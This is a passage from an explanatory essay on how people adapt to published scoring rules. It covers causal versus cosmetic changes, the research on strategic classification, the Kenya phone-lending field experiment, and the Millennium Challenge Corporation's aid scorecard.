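When practice and contributions compete for applicants' time, applicants give up practice to contribute and become worse engineers. The company would see the same rise in scores in the top and bottom rows. To predict whether its filter will help, it needs to know what causes skill and what the various changes require of applicants.

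Rewarding a causal indicator can also do harm. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, imagine a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but can't see how defensively they drive. Of these factors, only the licence and defensive driving cause lower accident costs.

| What the insurer rewards | Does it reduce accident costs itself? | What happens when customers acquire it for the discount |
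|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | They drive more defensively to protect their new car, which is worth 2 units |
| Driving a minivan | No | Nothing changes |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes, by 1 unit | They understand motorcyclists better but become thrill-seekers, a net loss of 1 unit |

An insurer that wants safer roads should reward car ownership. One that wants accurate prices may prefer to use minivan ownership, because people who already drive minivans are often careful parents. One that wants its formula to reflect what actually reduces accident costs should give weight to the licence. Shavit and colleagues show that, in their model, these three aims coincide if the insurer can see everything that affects accidents, but can conflict if it can't.

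### Why designing for improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that induce improvement is at least as hard as working out which way causes run. Suppose someone had a method for solving every design problem of this type. Given data and a description of what changes cost people, it would return a rule that induces improvement, or report that there isn't one. If you knew which quantities were directly linked, you could use this method to find the direction of every link:

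1. Pick a linked pair, such as contributions and skill, and treat skill as true quality.
2. Describe a world in which people can change their contributions for free, but any other change costs more than a rule could ever pay them.
3. Ask the method for a rule that induces improvement. If contributions affect skill, there is such a rule and the method will return one. If skill affects contributions, nothing people do to their contributions can change their skill, so the method will report failure.
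4. Repeat for every other pair.

The answer to each design problem therefore reveals the direction of one link. The best change may differ from person to person, so the rule has to know where each person started. The proof therefore adds a duplicate record of everyone's original contributions, which is too hard for anyone to alter.

The argument assumes that whenever one thing causes another, people can change the cause in some way that raises the effect on average. This usually seems reasonable, but one exception is a fair bet, where the stake affects how much you win or lose but no choice of stake raises your average winnings. Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each quantity depends on its causes plus independent random noise, given some standard technical conditions.

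They find the same difficulty in earlier work that seemed to avoid the question. Several papers assume that a change takes more effort the more it raises true quality, and that changes which don't raise quality take no effort. Anyone who can specify these levels of effort already knows what affects quality. In a simple linear model, you could check each indicator by working out how much effort it takes to move it slightly up and slightly down. If neither takes any effort, the indicator isn't a cause of quality.

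Miller and colleagues write that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", since nothing prevents a designer from doing causal research. The theorem is also about a method that could solve every such problem, while the software company has only one filter to design. The company could pay a random selection of junior programmers to work on open-source projects and test their skills a year later. It could also guess, and might be right, but a rise in applicants' scores wouldn't confirm the guess.

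### Learning from the way people adapt

The company may not need a separate experiment, because every rule it publishes is a kind of experiment. Applicants respond to it, and the company can see what happens to their skill. Shavit and colleagues use this to avoid the difficulty Miller and colleagues identified, which applies when only past data is available.

In this procedure, the company first announces that none of its indicators will count, and measures the applicants' average skill. It then rewards each indicator on its own, with a new group of applicants each time, and measures how much average skill rises. With *d* indicators this takes *d* + 1 rounds, though the company could save time by testing different rules on different groups at once. Finally, it weights each indicator in proportion to the gain from rewarding it.

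Suppose average skill is 50 when nothing counts, 53 when only contributions count, and 54 when only professional certificates count. The gains are 3 and 4 points, so the weights should be in the ratio 3 to 4. The model requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, since otherwise the company could get any amount of effort by promising ever larger rewards. The weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.8, and the expected gain is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 points, more than the gain from either indicator alone.

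With this procedure, the company doesn't have to find out whether contributions cause skill. In the example with practice, it would see skill rise or fall by 0.5 when it rewarded contributions. But the calculation depends on the model's assumptions, especially that true quality is a weighted sum of people's characteristics and that cost grows with the square of effort.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) tries to estimate the causal effects themselves by treating the published rules as instruments. In statistics, an instrument is something that shifts an indicator and can affect the outcome only through that shift. The method wouldn't work for the car insurer, because a discount for owning a car also changes how people drive.

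A company might not have to plan its experiments. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, argue that ordinary retraining, where the selector periodically refits its rule to recent data, can reveal which indicators are causal. They imagine a university where high school grades and the make of car that an applicant's parents drive to the visit day both predict success. Suppose the two have always matched perfectly, so the university can't tell from the data which one matters and gives each half the weight. A student with a grade of 6, whose parents' car is rated 6, then rents one rated 10. The formula predicts a success of 8, but the student achieves only 6. After enough such errors, refitting the formula will reduce the weight on cars. If another student raises their grade from 6 to 10 by studying, their success rises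 too, and refitting increases the weight on grades.

The weights approach their true values as the number of people grows. With retraining suitably spaced, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number, so four times as many people halve it. But several conditions have to hold:

- People must really invest in what the indicator measures. If students cheat in exams instead of studying, their marks rise and their success doesn't, even though studying would have helped. The university could wrongly conclude that exam performance is unimportant.
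- People must not always change two indicators together, because the data then can't show which of them mattered.
- Someone has to change every indicator. The data can't show what happens when people change something that nobody has changed.

The last condition can easily fail. Suppose two indicators both raise true quality, and the second raises it by twice as much for the same effort. If the initial rule favours the first, everyone works only on that one. Any weight on the second indicator then fits the data. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which sets this one to zero, so nobody ever has a reason to work on the better indicator.

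Bechavod and colleagues solve this by having the selector put a large weight on things nobody has tried yet. This works in the model, but real applicants may spend months on something that turns out to be worthless. They say that a bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about customers just to see what happens, which is a fair objection to testing one indicator at a time. Their own method is gentler because it uses all the data, but it still has to experiment on people.

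Shavit and colleagues say that their methods suit outcomes that arrive soon after decisions, such as short-term creditworthiness, better than long-term professional success. Hiring is therefore a difficult case. Their methods also assume new people in every round, and predictions get worse while the selector is experimenting. In both models the selector sees the outcome for everyone, but a company mostly learns how good an engineer is by hiring them. This problem would be worse in the road-safety scheme, where an AI model that funds one policy a year would get results for only that policy.

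### Pass marks when the change may be real

In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the best pass mark depended on whether the easiest way to gain points was to improve or to fake improvement. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) study rules that take into account the improvement they will cause. Designing such a rule is awkward because the designer needs to know how good people will be after they adapt, and that depends on the rule, which hasn't been chosen yet.

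In a small example, six applicants score 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their chances of being competent are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 85% and 90%. If nobody adapted, the company would set the pass mark at 5 and accept everyone who was more likely than not to be competent. But each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 2 points if that is enough to pass. The table shows how many mistakes the company should expect, counting both competent people it rejects and incompetent people it accepts.

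| Pass mark | Expected mistakes if the extra points are cosmetic | Expected mistakes if the extra points are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 1.15 |

If the extra points don't reflect real improvement, the company should raise the mark by the full 2 points, to 7. If they do, 6 is better, because the company should want to accept an applicant who works up from 4 to 6 and now has an 80% chance of being competent. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise find that the best mark in the one-dimensional case lies between the naive mark and the one that assumes pure gaming. They also find that when the designer can't work out the best rule, the rule that assumes pure gaming is the better substitute of the two, as it is here.

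The "real" column assumes that an applicant who climbs to 6 is as likely to be competent as one who was there all along. Shrivastava and colleagues also assume that the original link between indicators and quality survives adaptation. They defend this assumption for indicators that reflect investments in skill or substantive credentials, rather than signals alone. That is reasonable for a demanding course, but for open-source contributions it assumes the answer to the question Miller and colleagues began with. If skill leads to contributions rather than the reverse, the "cosmetic" column applies, and the company may not be able to tell this from past data.

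### Who decides what counts as gaming?

When people call a change "gaming", they usually mean that someone did something wrong as well as that true quality stayed the same. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement of wrongdoing usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. Bambauer and Zarsky think it fair to assume that people will more often call a strategy cheating when low-status people use it, and shrewd when high-status people use a similar one. They also admit in a footnote that, to keep their definition simple, they pretend there is a true and objective version of the world to measure against.

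This disagreement is central to search engine optimisation, in which consultants help websites rank higher in search results. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises Malte Ziewitz's ethnographic study of the "ethical work" that UK consultants do. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures*, an essay on the same industry, describes an "ever-shifting line" between legitimate optimisation and manipulation. The search companies that rank the sites also decide which changes are acceptable. They generally tolerate the consultants, but may penalise a site or drop it from their results if they think it has gone too far.

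The causal definition offers some protection against this. If a search engine's purpose is to find pages that help people, then whether a change made a page more helpful is a question of fact, and the search company can get it wrong. A site's owner could show that readers have found what they need faster since the change. But the definition takes the purpose as given, and the search company chooses that too.

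In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) studied users' perspectives by collecting 8,875 tweets that mentioned the "Twitter algorithm" or a variant of the phrase. They classified a sample of 718 by theme, and about 17% of these involved attempts to control what the algorithm did. The sample doesn't represent Twitter users in general, but it shows a wide range of motives.

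Some users, for instance, urged others to criticise a politician's tweet by posting a screenshot of it, because they believed that sharing the tweet itself would count as engagement and lead the algorithm to show it to more people. The screenshots probably made Twitter's ranking worse if true quality means the amount of engagement, since they withheld some. They may have made it better if true quality means showing people what they value, because the algorithm no longer counted disapproval as interest. The causal definition gives a clear answer only after someone has chosen between these two aims.

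Other cases are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the aim. One user joked that people should write "kale" instead of "kill" because Twitter was suspending accounts that used "kill" sarcastically. Suppose the aim is to remove people who make real threats. Changing a word makes nobody less dangerous, so it counts as gaming under the causal definition, even when it prevents the mistaken suspension of someone who was being sarcastic. Like the health ministry's change, it affects presentation. But someone who makes real threats could use the same trick, so telling the cases apart requires asking both whether the person changed and whether the decision became more accurate.

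Burrell and colleagues go further and argue that, as a matter of dignity, people have an interest in some control over systems that classify them, even if it makes those systems somewhat less accurate. They don't claim that all such control is good. Some users in their data complained that others were reporting harmless role-play as violent to get accounts suspended. They call for clearer definitions of legitimate control but don't say where the limit should be.

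The label also matters because organisations use the threat of gaming to justify keeping their rules secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) dispute this justification in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, arguing that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even when its owner discloses a lot. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, proposes that gaming should count as a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. Suppose a woman rewords a true account of her illness so that a benefits model will recognise it. An agency that wants to reach everyone who qualifies should welcome this, although one that wants to pay less would object.

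## A phone app in Kenya: the measured cost of revealing the rule

A selector that can't tell real changes from cosmetic ones could assume that all of them are cosmetic. It would then predict how people will respond to each possible scoring rule and choose the one that works best after they have responded, called a *strategy-robust rule*.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out this approach in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, the selector first publishes a rule, and each person then responds in whatever way benefits them most. The selector anticipates these responses and looks for the rule that will still sort people correctly, judged by what they were like before they changed anything. No change can therefore count as an improvement. Finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, but the paper gives a fast method that works under certain assumptions about how hard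 it is for people to change.

To use this approach, a selector has to know how much each change costs people. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) measured those costs in a field experiment in Kenya and then tested the resulting rules on the participants.

### Fitting the rule to the response

In their model, the score is a constant α plus a weighted sum of the indicators, written β′*x*, where *x* lists a person's natural behaviour and β lists the weights. Changing behaviour from *x* to *x*\* costs ½(*x*\* − *x*)′*C*(*x*\* − *x*). This is the cost formula from the hiring example, with a matrix *C* that covers any number of indicators. The best response is

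*x*\* = *x* + *C*⁻¹β,

so behaviour shifts by the inverse of the cost matrix times the weights. With a single indicator, the shift is the weight divided by the cost.

An ordinary regression picks α and β to minimise the average of (*y* − α − β′*x*)², where *y* is the quantity the selector wants to estimate. The strategy-robust version minimises the average of (*y* − α − β′(*x* + *C*⁻¹β))². The weights β appear twice because they affect both the score and the behaviour being scored.

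Suppose a lender estimates borrowers' incomes from the texts they send and the calls they receive. The two indicators are unrelated, each is measured in standard deviations from the average, and income is 3 × texts + 2 × calls. Nobody can fake calls, and only half the borrowers can fake texts. That half adds 2 units of texts for every point of weight the lender gives texts.

An ordinary regression gives texts a weight of 3. The fakers add 6 units of texts and gain 18 points. If the lender subtracts the average gain of 9 points from everyone, it still scores the fakers 9 points too high and the honest borrowers 9 points too low. The table shows the average squared error at this weight and at lower ones, after subtracting the average gain at each weight.

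| Weight on texts | Error from underusing texts | Error from faking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The strategy-robust method gives texts a weight of 1 and keeps the weight of 2 on calls. Ignoring texts would be better than using the ordinary regression but worse than giving them a little weight. Björkegren and colleagues similarly found in simulations that leaving out the most easily faked behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, because those behaviours still carried useful information.

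Faking causes errors because some people are better at it than others. If every borrower added the same number of texts, the lender could subtract a fixed amount from every score and lose no accuracy, although the borrowers would have wasted their effort. If higher-income borrowers were better at faking, faking would itself be a sign of income. Björkegren and colleagues show that their method then puts more weight on the faked indicator.

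### Why refitting isn't enough

Many organisations respond to gaming by refitting their rule to recent data. In the lender's case, the weight on texts never settles. After the first round of faking, texts barely predict income, so refitting cuts the weight from 3 to 0.3. Borrowers then have little reason to fake, texts predict income well again, and the next refit raises the weight to 2.75. Eventually the weight alternates between about 2.6 and 0.4.

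Björkegren and colleagues simulated a similar case with three indicators. The ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people responded. After a thousand rounds of refitting, the error still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

The lender could refit the rule and get the same weight back only at a weight of about 1.2. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study situations like this, where data becomes less informative the more strongly decisions depend on it. They find that the selector does better by giving the data less weight than at this fixed point. In the example, the best weight is 1.

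The lender will be tempted to abandon the flatter rule. Once borrowers have adapted to a weight of 1, the lender will estimate from its data that raising the weight to 1.5 would cut the error from 5 to 4.5 if nobody reacted. But the fakers would react and the error would rise to 7.3, so the lender has to commit to keeping the weight at 1. Frankel and Kartik suggest that search engines and governments targeting aid may be able to make this kind of commitment. In a competitive market, such as lending based on credit scores, they expect decisions to settle at the fixed point, so any improvement would need government policy or collusion between firms.

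### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The experiment in Kenya imitated apps that decide whether to lend by analysing how people use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to its estimate of their income, intelligence or some other characteristic.

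The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and gave the app to 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments in advance, was to recruit about 1,200, but their budget grew. The app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as the timing of calls and texts, battery levels and which apps people opened. Every week it offered each participant a new "challenge", and the researchers sent any earnings by mobile money.

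The experiment, which ran through 2019 and into January 2020, had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, people received the same payment however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour.
2. In simple challenges, the app paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 3 shillings for each text sent after 6pm. Some challenges instead deducted money for each call or text. The responses showed how much it cost people to change each behaviour.
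3. In complex challenges, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the person was, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary or a strategy-robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and sliders for working out what they would earn.

The next table is based on costs that Björkegren and colleagues estimated from the simple challenges. Dividing a reward of one US cent (about one shilling) by each cost gives the weekly change that the model predicts for a typical person.

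| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Predicted change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | Almost none |

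Texts were much easier to fake than calls, and simple counts were easier to fake than averages or measures of variation. Participants also sent more texts when the app paid for missed incoming calls, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found faking about 9% easier than others did, but the differences between individuals were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

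These estimates changed the rule for guessing income. The ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.542 cents for each call made and nothing for texts received, and deducted 0.107 cents for each text sent and 0.121 cents for each evening text. Both rules used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could read them on a small screen.

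### What disclosure cost

The researchers compared each payment with the amount the person should have received, given the income or other characteristic recorded at the start. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) across all complex challenges.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while disclosing the robust rule increased its error by about 11%. Björkegren and colleagues give a figure of 9.3%, which is the increase in error from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one.

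When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's advantage of about 50 cents was statistically significant across all the challenges together. For the income challenge alone, the difference was 19 cents, which could easily have been chance with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each disclosed rule. The rules were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income in Björkegren and colleagues' regressions.

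The 23% is less secure than the ranking of the two rules. An earlier, simple challenge had already paid some participants to change a behaviour that their complex challenge used. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded these people, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did no measurable harm, though the secret figure is imprecise in this smaller sample. The robust rule's error under disclosure was still lower, at $4.11. The researchers also chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed for them, and they acknowledge that this favours cases where faking matters most, so the gap may be smaller for an average prediction problem.

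Their model predicted that under disclosure the robust rule's error would be $4.02, which was close to the actual figure, and the ordinary rule's $7.78, which was far too high. They conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are especially easy to game, even if it can't predict exactly how much people would game them. If so, rough cost estimates may be good enough. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. One wrote that they would call a friend and leave the line open all day. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30), but in simulations a rule based on these guesses achieved most of the possible gain for income and none for intelligence.

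### When the changes are real

The design could not have detected an improvement, because the researchers recorded people's characteristics at the start. Making more calls doesn't raise the income someone has already reported, and nobody could go back and change the number of texts they had sent in their first week, which was another of the characteristics. Every response to the rewards was therefore gaming, and the 23% is the loss from disclosure when adaptation can't bring real improvement.

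Real lending may be different. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. They offer this as evidence that borrowers try to influence lenders' decisions. But someone who has saved money may really be better able to repay a loan.

We can change the lender's example by replacing texts with savings and keeping the other numbers the same. Each extra unit of savings now makes a borrower 3 points more creditworthy. With a weight of 3, the half who can save more add 6 units, average creditworthiness rises by 9 points, and the scores are exactly right. A lender that mistook the saving for gaming would choose a weight of 1. Average creditworthiness would then rise by only 3 points, losing two thirds of the improvement, and the average squared error would be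 8 instead of 0.

A strategy-robust rule is most likely to underweight indicators that people can change easily, including those through which they could most easily improve. Its designer needs to know both how hard a change is to make and whether it is a real improvement, but the simple challenges in Kenya measured only the difficulty. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the Kenya paper, points out that relying only on causal indicators may make predictions less accurate.

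### Who pays for robustness

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue that a more accurate rule can be worse for the people it judges, even when every change they make is gaming. They define a rule's social burden as the average effort or expense qualified people need to be accepted. This includes, for example, the effort of the competent student who cheated only because the school had raised its pass mark. They show that raising the mark to guard against gaming increases this burden, and that disadvantaged groups can bear more of it.

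Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, look at groups that differ in how easily they can game a rule. Suppose that people with a natural score of at least 60 repay their loans and others don't, and that city borrowers can add up to 10 points while rural borrowers can add up to 4. A pass mark of 70 is right for the city, but it excludes rural borrowers who score from 60 to 65. A mark of 64 is right for the countryside, but it accepts city borrowers who score from 54 to 59. Any mark in between makes some of both mistakes. The paper also finds cases where subsidizing the disadvantaged group's efforts to raise its scores leaves both groups worse off, because the selector changes its rule in response.

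These objections apply most directly to rules made robust by raising the pass mark. Lowering the weight on texts instead, as in the first lending example, helps honest borrowers on average. The ordinary rule scored them 9 points too low, and the robust rule only 1 point too low.

### Keeping the rule secret

In Kenya, the secret ordinary rule was more accurate than the disclosed robust rule, with an error of $3.78 against $4.13, but few organisations could keep a rule that secret for years. Each secret challenge lasted only a week, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge about a characteristic after showing them a formula for it.

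Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who studied a lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Gaming can do more damage to a secret rule that leaks than to a public one, because the secret rule's designer hasn't prepared for it. If the lender in the first example keeps its weight of 3 secret, each borrower who discovers it and can fake texts gains 18 points. Once about 1.5% of borrowers do this, the secret rule's average squared error exceeds the robust rule's 5. The benefits also go to people with inside knowledge or the time to experiment. In a contest with one winner, such as the road-safety scheme, a single ministry with a contact on the team that runs the AI model could spoil the result.

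Secrecy also prevents people from adapting in useful ways. When participants in Kenya knew only which characteristic the app was designed to detect, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one rewarded. When they saw the formula, about 75% went in the rewarded direction. That reduced accuracy in the experiment, but if the app had rewarded something worthwhile, keeping the formula secret would have misled people about what to do.

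*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) makes a better argument for a limited kind of secrecy. It considers a case where an employee has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the employee can concentrate on the easier one. An employee who dislikes risk and is unsure which task will count more can do some of both as insurance.

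Suppose a school caretaker has ten hours to divide between the garden and the boilers. An hour on the easier task earns 1.25 points, an hour on the other earns 1, and the caretaker's satisfaction grows with the square root of the points. If both tasks count equally, the caretaker spends all ten hours on the easier one. If a coin toss after the work is done decides which task counts, the best plan is to spend about 5.6 hours on the easier task and 4.4 on the other. The caretaker can know about the coin toss in advance, so the scheme doesn't depend on a secret that could leak.

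But the caretaker bears more risk, and the school may have to pay more to make up for it. Ederer and colleagues find that opaque schemes are more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done well and the employee has only a slight preference between them and a substantial dislike of risk. An employee who didn't mind risk would still spend all ten hours on the easier task.

People who balance their effort may still be gaming, though. In the harder version of the teacher's course, students who mix cheating and copying come out ahead whichever score the teacher picks, so choosing by coin toss won't make them study. In the road-safety contest, effort might not even be balanced. If the government drew lots after the deadline to decide whether forecasts or costings counted more, a ministry that expected to come second might put all its effort into an extravagant forecast and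 hope the draw favored forecasts.

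## Governments that reform to meet a published scorecard

Governments can often change what a scorecard is meant to measure, whereas the people in the Kenyan experiment could change how they used their phones but not the income they had already reported. If a published scorecard rewards vaccinating children and registering companies quickly, a government can vaccinate more children and rewrite its company law. Many governments have adapted their policies to one of two scorecards. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, offers large grants to poorer countries that pass a set of published indicators. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it for a local firm to do business.

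### Pass marks for foreign aid

Donors used to pay governments in return for promises of reform, and often paid again when nothing happened. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011) notes that Kenya agreed to agricultural reform four times in 15 years and backtracked each time once it had the money. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), which President George W. Bush proposed in 2002 and Congress created in 2004, instead lets countries that already score well apply for a compact, a five-year grant for projects meant to raise growth. Among recipients with usable data, MCC money averaged 4% of government spending and 14% of all aid, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2014).

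The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 22 indicators, all from outside organisations, under the headings of ruling justly, encouraging economic freedom and investing in people. To pass the scorecard, a country must

- pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators,
- pass the indicator for personal freedom, and
- pass the indicator for either control of corruption or government accountability.

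The agency's board then uses its own judgement to choose among countries, so passing doesn't guarantee a grant.

Inflation, personal freedom and government accountability have fixed pass marks. On every other indicator, a country has to beat the median of countries with similar incomes. If every country in a group raised its primary school completion rate for girls by ten percentage points, the same countries would pass as before. A country can also start to fail without getting worse, if the others improve.

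Some indicators are much closer than others to something worth having. Immunization, which the agency scored until its latest revision, is clearly a causal indicator, because a vaccine protects a child whatever the government's motive for providing it. Public spending on health can rise without making anyone healthier. The control of corruption indicator measures perceptions, combining many surveys of how corrupt a country seems to be. Because the agency has treated a missing figure as a fail, a country can sometimes gain a pass just by collecting statistics. Niger's government set up a committee to work on both its policies and its data. Better data is a helpful presentation change, like the health ministry's citations.

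For two decades the corruption index mattered more than any other number on the scorecard, because a country at or below the median on it failed however well it did on everything else. Charles Kenny argues in the Center for Global Development's *The Millennium Challenge Corporation's New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, as he and two colleagues first did in 2014, that the index is noisy, moves slowly, and has an unclear relationship to what governments do about corruption. This could frustrate a reformer such as Sierra Leone, which passed only six indicators in the mid-2000s. It then gave its anti-corruption agency more staff and powers, spent more on health, and vaccinated more children. It passed the scorecard for fiscal year 2013 but failed the next year on control of corruption.

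### Did candidate countries reform more?

The agency uses the term "MCC effect" for the reforms that its criteria inspire. To measure it, researchers have to estimate what candidate countries would have done without the MCC, and each study does this with a different comparison group.

Johnson and Zajonc made the first attempt in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006). They compared low-income countries, which could win MCC money from the start, with slightly richer countries that became candidates only in 2006. After allowing for the trend among the richer countries, they found that the poorer ones improved 25% more indicators after the MCC's announcement than before it. They found no matching rise in economic growth. But their data stopped in 2004, the year the agency issued its first scorecards, so during most of the period a government couldn't look up which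 indicators it was failing. Many of the indicators also lag policy changes by years.

Johnson and Zajonc returned to the question with Gene Goldstein-Plesser in the study for the inspector general, which has the same title as their first paper and uses data up to 2012. This time they compared the candidates with middle-income countries that were too rich for the MCC but had incomes below $10,000 a head. The candidates again improved faster, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. But the two groups had already been reforming at different rates before 2004, and once they controlled for those earlier trends, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was still positive, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a useful effect. The estimates for economic growth were too imprecise to rule out any plausible effect.

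The second test compared countries just below an indicator's pass mark with countries just above it. Those just below have an obvious reason to improve on that indicator, and those just above seem to have less. If the incentive works, the countries just below should improve more over the next three years. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and the study could rule out anything above 0.2.

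That is a fairly precise zero, but the test can miss an effect that makes both groups improve. When the pass mark is a median, a country just above it can easily fall below, so it also has a reason to keep improving. Bradley Parks, a political scientist whose data the USAID Office of Inspector General cites, found that 65% of the policy responses he traced to the MCC's criteria happened in countries that already had a compact or a threshold program (a smaller grant for countries close to qualifying).

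Öhler and colleagues looked only at corruption and expected the strongest response from countries just below the median, as with the students facing a pass mark. They compared the 14 low-income candidates in the second-lowest quarter with the 48 others. The table shows the average change in the control of corruption index, where one unit is one standard deviation across all countries.

| Period | 14 countries just below the median | 48 other candidates | Estimated MCC effect |
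|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 (before the MCC) | −0.12 | +0.04 | |
| 2002–04 | +0.09 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 2004–06 | +0.06 | +0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2006–08 | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0.14 |

The 14 countries gained 0.12 on the others in 2002–04, after losing 0.16 in the previous two years. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, which is 0.27 when calculated from unrounded figures. Öhler and colleagues conclude that the MCC's announcement had a strong effect, and that it faded as Congress gave the agency less money than Bush had promised and the first grants arrived late. They found no reliable effect among the countries furthest below the median.

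The later estimates depend heavily on the starting point. In 2006–08 the 14 countries did no better than the others, so all of the 0.14 comes from their decline in 2000–02. It counts as an MCC effect only if they would otherwise have kept declining at the same rate. Öhler and colleagues ran the same comparison on the years before the announcement to check whether countries that had dipped below the median tended to recover anyway, and found no such pattern. But 14 countries is a small group, and in a version that compared four-year periods, leaving out the Solomon Islands cut the estimate from 0.36 to 0.24.

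A deeper problem is that Öhler and colleagues measured the outcome with the same perceptions index that the scorecard used. If a government launches a loud anti-corruption campaign that impresses survey respondents, the index rises whether or not officials take fewer bribes. The researchers wanted to repeat the analysis with other corruption indexes, but those covered too few of the countries.

For *Does the "MCC Effect" Exist?*, Parks and Rice (2013) surveyed 640 people across 100 countries who had connections to the MCC's work. Respondents ranked the agency's criteria among the three most influential outside assessments of their governments, along with the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and *Doing Business*. They saw more influence on corruption and fiscal policy than on democratic rights, which makes sense if leaders will pass a budget law to get a grant but won't risk losing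 an election for one.

The survey is good evidence that ministers knew about the scorecard and discussed it. But it has no comparison group, and people who work with an aid agency may overestimate its influence. A larger survey by the research group AidData found that the MCC's eligibility process was not very influential (reported in Center for Global Development, 2015). The inspector general's office took the view that the effect is real in certain countries, but not large or common enough to show up in statistics on the indicators. That view fits most of this evidence.

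### The hurdle after 2025

The MCC nearly lost its grant programs in 2025. In April, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency ordered major cuts. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), published the next month, requested no money for compacts. The agency survived, but Devex, a development news site, reported that the agency had ended two regional compacts, five other compacts and five threshold programs. Congress then gave it $830 million for fiscal year 2026 but took back $661 million of earlier funds. For 2027, the administration has requested $609 million and proposed cancelling another $385 million from earlier years.

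The agency also changed its criterion, starting with the scorecards for fiscal year 2026, so that a country that fails on control of corruption can pass on government accountability instead. This removed the hurdle that Kenny had criticised, but he objects equally to its replacements, which also depend mostly on perceptions. He points out that poor countries tend to do badly on the measures with fixed pass marks. Under the new rules, 62% of the richest group of candidates pass, compared with only 33% of the poorest.

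Kenny also lists nine countries, including Ecuador and Bolivia, that pass the new scorecard but would have failed at the old corruption hurdle. In December 2025, the Millennium Challenge Corporation's board invited Ecuador to develop a compact and Bolivia to develop a threshold program, according to the agency's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The board praised Ecuador's strong performance on the scorecard and also mentioned American partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes adding an "America First lens" to the selection process. The board's next selections are due in December 2026.

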